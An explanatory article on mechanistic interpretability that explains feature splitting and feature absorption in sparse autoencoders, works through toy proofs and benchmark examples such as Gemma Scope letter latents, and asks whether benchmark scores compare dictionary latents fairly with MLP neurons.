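# Feature splitting and feature absorption scores, and whether they compare sparse autoencoders fairly with neurons

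## Neurons, dictionary latents and the benchmarks that score them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a long vector of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each learned unit, or latent, will correspond to a concept a person can name, such as "Korean text" or "starts with S". The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a model's parts produce its behavior.

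Dictionaries have known faults, including feature splitting and feature absorption. In feature splitting, a larger or sparser dictionary divides a concept among several latents where a smaller one used a single latent. In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some instances because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead. Benchmarks now score such faults, and researchers have begun to run the same benchmarks on a model's own neurons. Whether comparing the two sets of scores is meaningful depends on what neurons and latents have in common.

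### What a neuron is

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it carries a vector that is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers) process each token on its own and hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

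The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. With $x$ for the layer's input at one token,

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i+b,\qquad a_i(x)=\phi(k_i\cdot x+c_i).$$

Each index $i$ is one neuron, with an input direction $k_i$, an activation $a_i$ and an output direction $v_i$. The dot product $k_i\cdot x$ is large when the input points along the neuron's input direction. The nonlinear function $\phi$ turns negative values into zero or near zero, and the layer adds $v_i$ to its output in proportion to the activation. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) write the layer this way in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, following an older reading of it as a memory in which the input directions are keys and the output directions are the stored values. Interpretability researchers can't choose these vectors or how many there are. An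 MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which is 9,216 neurons per layer in Google's Gemma-2-2B.

In a gated MLP, which the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families use, a neuron has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$. Its activation is the product $\sigma(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$, which can be negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that when this activation is large, the neuron is approximately selective for a single direction, which is $u_i+g_i$ if $u_i\cdot x$ is positive and $u_i-g_i$ if it is negative. They therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

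### Polysemanticity and superposition

There is good reason to expect neurons to be meaningful, because the function $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons' axes different from every other direction in the layer's activation space, so concepts are somewhat more likely to line up with them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since rotating it together with all the matrices that act on it would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

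Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We can infer little about what the model is processing from knowing that this neuron is active.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. An $n$-dimensional space can hold only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy network that had to store five synthetic input features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest.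 At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing features this way causes interference, because one active feature can make others appear weakly active, but rare features seldom occur together and the nonlinearity can filter out small errors. If language models store concepts in the same way, the concepts cannot all line up with neurons, and polysemantic neurons are unavoidable.

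Superposition is not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried training models with activations so sparse that superposition could not occur, and individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally likely concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training for next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This result was a reason to decompose the model's activations after training, with a different objective, rather than redesign the model.

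### What a dictionary learns instead

Bricken and colleagues took that route with sparse autoencoders, as did Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. If concepts are directions that do not coincide with neurons, a separate network can search for those directions. In its standard form an autoencoder has an encoder, which computes the latents' activations $h$ from a model activation $x$, and a decoder, which rebuilds $x$ from them:

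$$h=\text{ReLU}(W_E\,x+b_E),\qquad \hat{x}=W_D\,h+b_D=\sum_i h_i\,d_i+b_D.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each latent has an input direction (a row of $W_E$), an activation $h_i$ and an output direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_D$). This is the MLP formula with different symbols, and Bricken and colleagues preferred the design partly for that reason. They worried that a stronger algorithm might recover structure from the activations even if the model itself had no way to use it.

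The difference lies in the training. An autoencoder minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1,$$

where the left-hand term penalises errors of reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises activity. The model's own training minimises next-token loss, with no such charge on active neurons. Ye and colleagues do point to earlier findings that MLP activations are fairly sparse anyway, so the contrast is one of degree in the result even if it is absolute in the objective.

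Training a dictionary involves choosing its width and its sparsity, and neither choice has an equivalent for neurons. Width is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a single layer of 512 neurons. The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ controls sparsity, which is usually measured by L0, the average number of units active on one token; a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. Good reconstruction at a low L0 does not guarantee good latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench* that a dictionary of infinite width with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing about the model.

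A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed transcoders as wide, sparse substitutes for MLP layers in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each.

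Transcoder latents are the closest counterpart to neurons, because both map the same input to the same output. Keeping only the $k$ largest neuron activations on each token and setting the others to zero gives neurons an L0 too. Shabalin and Piotrowski observe that an MLP pruned in this way is itself a narrow transcoder. They also compared weights across 13 open-source transcoders and found that latents whose input and output directions both match a single neuron make up close to half of the active latents in late layers. However, when Ye and colleagues kept only ten neurons per token in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which was not trained to work with so few, those ten explained only 16% of the variance in the layer's output.

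### Probes, precision and recall

Researchers need labelled examples and a classifier to test whether any of these units tracks a concept. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict whether a concept is present. Its weights define a direction in activation space, the probe direction, which later serves as the reference for where the model represents the concept. The negative examples must be chosen carefully. Gurnee and colleagues note that if a probe for politicians is trained with random tokens as negative examples, it may have found only the concept "person".

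A k-sparse probe uses at most $k$ units. With $k=1$, it tests whether a single neuron or latent is enough to detect a concept. Finding the best set of $k$ units among thousands is a hard combinatorial problem, so a common shortcut is to rank the units by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, then fit a classifier to the top $k$. Gurnee and colleagues developed k-sparse probing for neurons before the dictionary benchmarks existed, and applied it to more than 100 concepts in seven models.

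Accuracy is a poor guide when a concept is rare, because a probe that always answers "no" will mostly be right. Two other measures do better. Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it catches. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test tokens start with S, and that a crude one-unit probe predicts S whenever its unit fires. A latent that fires on 60 tokens, all starting with S, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. A neuron that fires on 300 tokens, including all 100 that start with S, has a precision of 0.33, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5.

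Precision and recall are more informative separately than combined in the F1 score. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that low precision with high recall indicates either a polysemantic unit or one for a broader concept than the label, while high precision with low recall indicates a unit for a narrower concept. Splitting and absorption, the characteristic faults of dictionaries, would also lower recall, since other latents handle part of the concept. Polysemanticity, the characteristic fault of neurons, lowers precision instead, so a test that looks for only one kind of error will tend to favor the units that make the other kind.

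### SAEBench

Until 2025, most work on new autoencoder designs reported how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues doubted that this measured what dictionary users care about, so they built SAEBench. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000, and scored them on eight metrics.

| Metric | What it measures |
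|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the model's predictive performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the original activation |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict, from its own written description of a latent, which passages activate that latent |
| k-sparse probing | How accurately a probe on the $k$ most relevant latents detects a labelled concept |
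| Feature absorption | How much of a "starts with this letter" concept sits in latents other than the main ones that track it |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some latents can alter one attribute of an entity (the country Paris is in) and leave another alone (the language people speak there) |
| Unlearning | How far suppressing chosen latents lowers accuracy on hazardous biology questions without lowering it on unrelated subjects |
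| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How far zeroing a few latents rids a classifier of an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether zeroing the latents for one class harms the probe for that class and spares the probes for other classes |

Karvonen and colleagues argue against averaging the eight scores into one number, because their scales and noise levels differ and any weighting would be arbitrary. They also found that many of the scores change with L0, the average number of active latents per token, so they advise comparing designs across a range of L0 values, from roughly 20 to 200.

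The software allows neurons to be scored in place of latents. Most of the metrics need only an activation to read and an output direction to project, and a neuron has both. Karvonen and colleagues themselves used MLP neurons as a baseline for automated interpretability, and the latents scored higher. Ye and colleagues then ran neurons through the whole suite and judged that neurons and dictionaries scored in a similar range.

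Being able to compute these scores for neurons does not make the comparison fair. Karvonen and colleagues designed their metrics for comparing autoencoders trained on the same model, and caution against reading much into some comparisons outside that setting. Neurons do come from the same model, but they have no adjustable width, and their L0 changes only if someone discards part of the layer's output. Intact neurons reconstruct the layer perfectly by definition, since they are the layer. The absorption metric began as a way to study one particular failure of sparse autoencoders, and Karvonen and colleagues later turned it into a general measure of quality. It is unclear whether a score built to detect faults in learned units can rank those units against neurons, which were trained differently.

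## How feature splitting divides one concept among several latents

When a concept splits, each resulting latent covers only some of the concept's cases. Bricken and colleagues named the effect in 2023, after noticing that similar latents formed clusters and that these clusters contained more latents in their wider dictionaries.

### What happens as a dictionary grows

Their most detailed example is base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Together, the three fired on about the same tokens as the original latent. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode readable text, which the researchers worked out after noticing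 its strong response to a token that decodes to six spaces.

The split between letters and digits matches a difference in the model's predictions. Both latents make further base64 tokens more likely, but the digit latent raises the probability of another digit much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It would have merged two neighboring digits into one token, so the token after a lone digit is probably not another digit.

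Latents for common words split as well. In one dictionary, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A small dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made next words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. A wider one had a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning, which did the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

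To trace such families across dictionaries, the researchers compared when pairs of latents fired and linked the pairs whose activations were similar enough. Latents from the small dictionary could merge as well as split in the larger one, so the links did not form a simple tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries cover the same concepts with less specific features. On this view, the choice of dictionary size is not very important, because a small dictionary summarizes a larger one.

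### Counting splits

The base64 example required examining individual latents closely. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to count splits automatically. The study used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, to identify which latents track the first letter of a token. First letters are convenient test concepts because the correct label is always clear.

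In a layer-0 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, two latents aligned with the probe for "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase l, such as the "la" inside a longer word. Latent 7657 fires on tokens that begin with a capital L, as in "Louise". Neither fully detects the letter alone, but a probe that uses both does much better than one that uses a single latent.

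The counting rule generalizes this observation:

1. Train a probe for the letter on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
2. Rank the latents by the size of their weights.
3. Train a new probe on the top latent alone and record its F1 score on held-out tokens.
4. Add the next latent, train again and record the new F1. If it has risen by more than 0.03, count another split.
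5. Continue with larger values of $k$. Chanin and colleagues went up to 15.

F1 for the letter L jumped between $k=1$ and $k=2$, while F1 for N stayed roughly level. Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.03 by judgment, after looking at cases like L, in which a split raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

Suppose that 100 test tokens start with the letter L, 85 lowercase and 15 capitalized, and that one latent fires on exactly the lowercase tokens and another on exactly the capitalized ones. The lowercase latent alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.85, so its F1 is 0.92. Adding the capital latent raises F1 to 1, which is enough to count as a split. If only five of the 100 tokens were capitalized, F1 would start at 0.97 and the rise would be below the threshold, even though the latents divided the letter in the same way. The count therefore depends partly on how common each piece of the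 concept is in the test data.

When Chanin and colleagues applied the rule to Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the average number of splits per letter rose as L0 fell. The L example suggests why. A dictionary could represent "Louise" with one latent for the letter L and another for capitalization, but a single latent for capital L represents both with one fewer active latent.

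The rule is applied to one dictionary at a time, but splitting is defined by comparing two. A high count shows that a probe works better with several latents, but a smaller dictionary might not have had a single latent for the same letter.

### Whether any width gives the right units

If the conjecture about true features is correct, widening a dictionary should bring it closer to a definitive list. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this prediction. It calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). The paper mainly studies eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and also uses two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

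Stitching tests whether a smaller dictionary is complete by copying a latent into it from a larger dictionary and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now adds it twice, and the latent is called a reconstruction latent. Trying every combination would take too much computing, so the latents were sorted into these two groups by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. In GPT-2, a latent was classed as novel if its output direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every output direction in the smaller dictionary.

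Widening a dictionary adds novel latents as well as splitting existing ones. In one dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match in a dictionary half its size. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. On tokens where this latent fired, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens. For the larger dictionary, the difference was 0.29. The smaller dictionary had failed to capture the phrase, so it was not a coarser version of the larger one.

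Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined concepts as well as divided them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent every colored shape with six latents, two of which fire at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square". It is sparser because only one latent needs to fire, but it contains no new information about colors or shapes.

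"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes a test of whether latents are combinations of simpler concepts. A second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, was trained on the 49,152 output directions of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder instead of on the model's activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into meta-latents for sports activities, words starting with R and references to Ireland, among others.

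Leask and colleagues checked these decompositions with GPT-4o-mini. For each of 1,000 sampled latents, they gave the model descriptions of the latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. This is fairly good evidence that meta-latents are related to the latent they make up, but the four wrong options came from random latents, so a rough match of topic would often have been enough.

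The decomposition also misses much of what distinguishes one latent from another, since the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the output directions. The meta-latents may not be more basic than the latents they make up, because even a dictionary of ideal units might have directions similar enough to compress. However, the meta-latents resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents, and replacing them with their nearest matches from ordinary dictionaries made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This suggests that latents in large dictionaries are built, at least in part, from the concepts that small dictionaries represent separately.

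Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete set of atomic units, and they advise researchers to try several widths for their task. They studied only two language models and none of the largest dictionaries. Their results still suggest that the number of splits is not a fixed property of a concept in a model, because it depends on the width and sparsity the researcher chooses.

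### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts may split because a single direction cannot represent them. In the language model Mistral-7B, the representations of the twelve months lie in calendar order around a ring, which spans two dimensions. A latent has one output direction, so changing its activation only moves the reconstruction along a line. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this mismatch in dimension causes splitting.

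Suppose the instances of a concept lie on a circle of radius $t$, and that only one latent may fire for the concept at a time. The dictionary must then approximate the circle with lines through its center. With $N$ evenly spaced lines, the worst-placed point is at an angle of $\pi/2N$ from the nearest line, and its reconstruction error is $t\sin(\pi/2N)$. Keeping the error below a tenth of the radius takes 16 latents, and keeping it below a hundredth takes 158.

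Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a concept occupies $d$ dimensions, at most $k$ latents may fire for it at once, and the error must not exceed $\varepsilon$, then for $k<d$ the number of latents must satisfy

$$N\ \ge\ C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on the error. For a three-dimensional concept with one active latent the exponent is 2, so the lower bound rises a hundredfold when the permitted error falls tenfold. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the pressure disappears, because $d$ perpendicular directions can reconstruct every instance exactly.

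Two assumptions limit what the theorem shows about real dictionaries. The first is that the instances fill a continuous patch of the concept's space. Twelve isolated points on a ring would need at most twelve latents, so the bound applies to months only if context spreads their representations out. The second is that fewer than $d$ latents can fire for the concept. A typical dictionary has dozens of latents active on each token, and using two of them for the month seems feasible, even though all the concepts in the token must share them.

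Even when a dictionary has enough active latents, adding another can lower the loss. Two latents that point in perpendicular directions can reconstruct a point halfway between them with activations of about $0.71t$ each, which add up to $1.41t$. A latent that points straight at it needs an activation of only $t$. The standard penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations, so the extra latent reduces the penalty for this point by about 30%, even though it adds nothing that the other two could not express. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, when instances are spread evenly and the penalty is not too strong, adding any new direction within the concept's space lowers the expected loss. Their proof uses the best possible activations for each input and does not cover designs that replace the penalty by keeping only the $k$ largest activations.

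They did test such a design on artificial data with concepts of known dimension. For 16-dimensional concepts, they counted the latents that made up 90% of the dictionary's contribution. Halving L0 from 64 to 32 raised that number from about 32 to 647 and worsened reconstruction. For four-dimensional concepts, the number stayed near eight. As one would expect from the theorem, the high-dimensional concepts fragmented first as the number of active latents fell.

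The evidence from real models is less direct. Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents in a standard dictionary for Mistral-7B that responded to month names. Twelve dominated the representation of the months but supplied only 28% of the activation within the set. Some of the other 65 may have responded more to the surrounding text than to the month.

### Whether splitting is a fault

Chanin and colleagues do not think splitting is necessarily a problem. The uppercase and lowercase latents for the letter L are both easy to find, and whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the question. Someone studying capitalization would want two. The base64 latents also helped researchers notice a distinction they had not been looking for.

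Feature splitting becomes a problem when a researcher needs a single latent for a concept. Zeroing latent 7112 to stop the model from using "starts with L" would not affect capital letters, and a detector built from 7112 would miss them. Any score that gives each concept one latent would also be lower because of the split, even though a reader might find the split sensible.

Splitting can also spread related information across several latents. Dalili and Mahdavi built an alternative autoencoder in which each unit is a group of several directions, so that one unit can represent a whole ring. They trained it on GPT-2 and tested it with ten families of concepts, including weekdays, colors and countries. For each family, they picked the units that best detected it, then trained a classifier to tell from those units which member was present. One group of six directions gave 86% accuracy, compared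 with 69% for up to six latents from the best standard dictionary. Ordinary latents were easier to describe, though each may capture only part of a concept. They scored 86% to 88% on automated interpretability, compared with 83% for the groups.

Other researchers treat splitting as a defect to remove. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to autoencoders treating latents as an unordered set when concepts form hierarchies. In their design, each specific latent has a more general parent and can fire only when the parent does. A latent for capital L could then exist beneath a general latent for L without replacing it.

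After training, it is hard to work out which latents split from the same concept. A common method treats one latent as the parent of another if the first is active nearly every time the second is. Cao and colleagues found a latent for times and dates, active on words such as "weekdays" and "morning", that passed this test as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat". It passed because it also fired weakly on political words, for no apparent reason.

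Splitting is least harmful when a person can state the rule that separates the latents, as with uppercase and lowercase letters. Feature absorption is a more harmful kind of splitting, because someone who sees what the general latent appears to mean has no reason to expect the exceptions.

### Running the count on neurons

The counting rule needs only a set of activations to choose from, so it can be applied to neurons as well as dictionary latents. The result would have to be interpreted differently for neurons, though, because there is no narrower version of the layer in which a single neuron held the concept. If a probe needs several neurons, the model may have used a distributed code from the beginning, representing the concept as a pattern across neurons that each help represent other things too.

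The rule can count a split even when one unit already covers the whole concept. The neuron from the earlier example fires on 300 tokens, including all 100 that start with S, and has an F1 of 0.5. If a second neuron fires on 100 of the 200 wrong tokens and on none of the S tokens, a probe can give it a negative weight and cancel those errors, which raises precision from 0.33 to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. The rule counts this as a split because the rise in F1 is far above 0.03, even though the second neuron doesn't represent any part of "starts with S".

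Adding a latent that detects part of the concept raises recall, while adding a neuron that corrects false alarms raises precision, so measuring both can help tell the two situations apart. A higher count for neurons than for latents would not by itself show that neurons split concepts more, because the extra neurons may be correcting false alarms.

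## Feature absorption and why training for sparsity causes it

Feature absorption affects pairs of concepts in which a specific concept, the child, implies a more general one, the parent. For example, "short" implies "starts with S". When both concepts are present, the child's latent activates and the parent's does not. The child latent's output direction includes the parent's direction, so the reconstruction still contains both concepts.

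### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues found the effect in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. The researchers gave the model a few words paired with their first letters, then had it name the first letter of a new word. Latent 6510 fired on nearly all the S words they displayed, but not on "short", even though a supervised probe could still detect the letter S in the model's activation on that word.

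Latent 1085 fired on "short" instead. It responds to variants of this one word, such as "SHORT". Its output direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction for S, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S words. The two differences roughly cancel, so latent 1085 adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally would.

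To test whether the model relied on this contribution, the researchers used ablation, which means setting a latent's activation to zero and measuring how the model's output changes. They measured the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the wrong letters. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced this gap by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent reduced it by well under 0.5.

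Latent 1085 presumably also represents the meaning of "short", so zeroing it could have harmed the answer for reasons unrelated to the first letter. The researchers therefore removed the part of its output direction along the probe direction and repeated the ablation. Ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model was getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that appears to be about a single word.

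If a latent that seemed to track deception had a gap like the one in latent 6510, a safety monitor that relied on it could miss cases it was meant to catch. Gaps also matter for editing a model's behavior. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named by zeroing the latent for the true letter and activating the one for another letter. Even in the dictionaries where this worked best, it succeeded completely on some tokens and did nothing on others. Absorption would produce that pattern, although they did not test whether it was the cause.

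### A dictionary for four known concepts

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a real language model, so it is hard to know what an ideal dictionary for one would look like. Chanin and colleagues built artificial data from four known concepts. They represented each concept by one of four perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, and made each input by adding the directions of the concepts present. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. They then trained an autoencoder with four latents and the standard penalty on activity.

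When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each and recovered all four directions. The researchers then let the second concept occur only when the first was present, keeping its frequency at 5% of inputs and changing nothing else.

The latent for the parent kept the correct output direction, but it now fired only when the parent was present without the child. The latent for the child still fired whenever the child was present, but its output direction now combined the parent's and child's directions. The other two latents still matched their concepts. Neither a shortage of latents nor superposition can explain the result, because the dictionary had a latent for every concept and the concepts' directions did not overlap.

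### Why merging lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption reduces the loss in this setting. Let $p$ be the parent's direction and $c$ the child's, and let $\delta$ measure absorption from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The proof considers dictionaries with these input and output directions:

| Latent | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $p-\delta c$ | $p$ |
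| Child's latent | $c$ | $c+\delta p$ |

If only the parent is present, its latent fires at 1, the child's latent stays off, and the output is $p$. If both are present, the input is $p+c$. The parent's latent then has an activation of

$$(p-\delta c)\cdot(p+c)=1-\delta,$$

and the child's latent has an activation of 1. The output is

$$(1-\delta)\,p+(c+\delta p)=p+c.$$

The reconstruction is therefore perfect at every level of absorption. The total activation on these inputs is $2-\delta$, so more absorption means a smaller sparsity penalty. With the frequencies from the toy experiment, the average total activation, or L1, falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

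Part of that saving comes from letting the child's output direction grow longer, since a longer vector needs a smaller activation to produce the same output. Many autoencoders rule this out by fixing every output direction at length 1. The merged latent must then fire at $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ to reconstruct both concepts, but this is still cheaper than two latents firing at 1:

| Input | Share of inputs | Total activation with separate latents | Total activation with absorption |
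|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 (two latents) | 1.41 (one latent) |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average L1** | | **0.30** | **0.27** |
| **Average L0** | | **0.30** | **0.25** |

Absorption lowers L1 by about 10% and L0 by about 17% without adding any reconstruction error. But the parent's latent now fires on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent, so its recall is 80%, though its precision is still perfect. In a follow-up run of the toy experiment, when both concepts were present, the merged latent fired at 1.42 and the parent's latent did not fire, almost exactly as calculated.

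The arithmetic also suggests why wider dictionaries absorb more. Suppose the parent still appears in 25% of inputs but has four children, each present in a different 5%. If every child has its own latent and absorbs the parent, the parent's latent fires on only the remaining 5% of inputs, and its recall falls to 20%. A wider dictionary has room for more latents as specific as "short", and each one can create another set of inputs where the parent's latent fails to fire.

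The proof compares only one family of solutions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a more general condition that any dictionary must meet if no small change would lower its L1-penalized loss. A dictionary fails this condition if one of its latents fires only when another is active, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. If a dictionary has separate latents for "dog" and "labrador", and the dog latent fires on every labrador, some small change will therefore always lower the loss. Latents for independent concepts can meet the condition because each concept varies over its full range while the other is absent.

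Dorrell checked the condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 Small. Among about 3,700 latents that were active often enough to test, no pair broke it on the kind of text used to train the dictionary. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active every time a latent for "as" or "like" was. This suggests that training discourages nested latents, though only on text like the training data. The check can't show whether absorption removed a particular nested pair or the dictionary avoided it in some other way. Still, the result means that a lack of nested latents is poor evidence that the language model itself has no hierarchies.

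### Partial absorption

In the first toy experiment, every concept had a strength of exactly 1 whenever it was present. Strengths in a language model probably vary, so Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with some variation in the parent's strength. The parent's latent then sometimes fired weakly instead of turning off:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Activation of the parent's latent | Activation of the child's latent |
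|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The merged latent has a single output direction, so it always adds parent and child in the same proportion. At an activation of 1.27, it supplies about 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent supplies the remaining 0.22 or 0.12, depending on the parent's strength. When that strength is only 0.75, the merged latent supplies slightly too much, and the parent's latent cannot subtract the excess because activations cannot be negative.

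Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. Whether it counts as a miss depends on the activation threshold a researcher uses for the latent. A test for any activity would detect the parent in the second and third rows of the table, but a test with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it.

### Splitting, hedging and missing concepts

After ordinary splitting, each latent still represents the letter, as with the uppercase and lowercase latents for L. In the "short" case, the latent that contains the letter information also represents something else. Cao and colleagues give the example of a latent for female names that fires on all of them except "Lily", because "Lily" has its own latent.

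Feature splitting and feature absorption are mathematically very similar. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the new categories is "none of the others". Both replace a parent and its children with latents that never fire together, and such latents can satisfy the optimality condition. They differ mainly in whether a person would find the resulting categories sensible, so any score that separates absorption from splitting has to choose a boundary between them.

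*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction, as when "fruit", "apple" and "banana" have no separate latents. In the "short" case, the child has its own latent, and the parent's direction has moved into that latent.

Narrow dictionaries have a different problem, called feature hedging (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, *Feature Hedging*, 2025). When a dictionary has too few latents to represent two related concepts separately, it can lower its reconstruction error by mixing some of one concept into the latent for the other. In a toy experiment with a parent, a child and only one latent, the latent mostly followed the parent but also included some of the child. Its cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent.

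Absorption makes the parent's latent respond less to the child but does not change its output direction, while hedging adds the child to both the input and output directions. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term of the loss, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not remove it in the parent and child experiment. It can also occur between concepts that are correlated but are not parent and child. If two concepts are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other.

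*Feature Hedging* measured the effect in real dictionaries by adding 64 latents, continuing the training, and checking how far the old output directions moved along the new ones. For comparison, a copy of each dictionary without the extra latents received the same additional training. Hedging was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most had tracked "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in those links. Its output direction had apparently included part of the style sheet feature, which had no latent of its own.

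Making a dictionary narrower to reduce absorption therefore tends to increase hedging. Some newer designs nest a small dictionary inside a larger one to prevent absorption, but the inner dictionary is prone to hedging.

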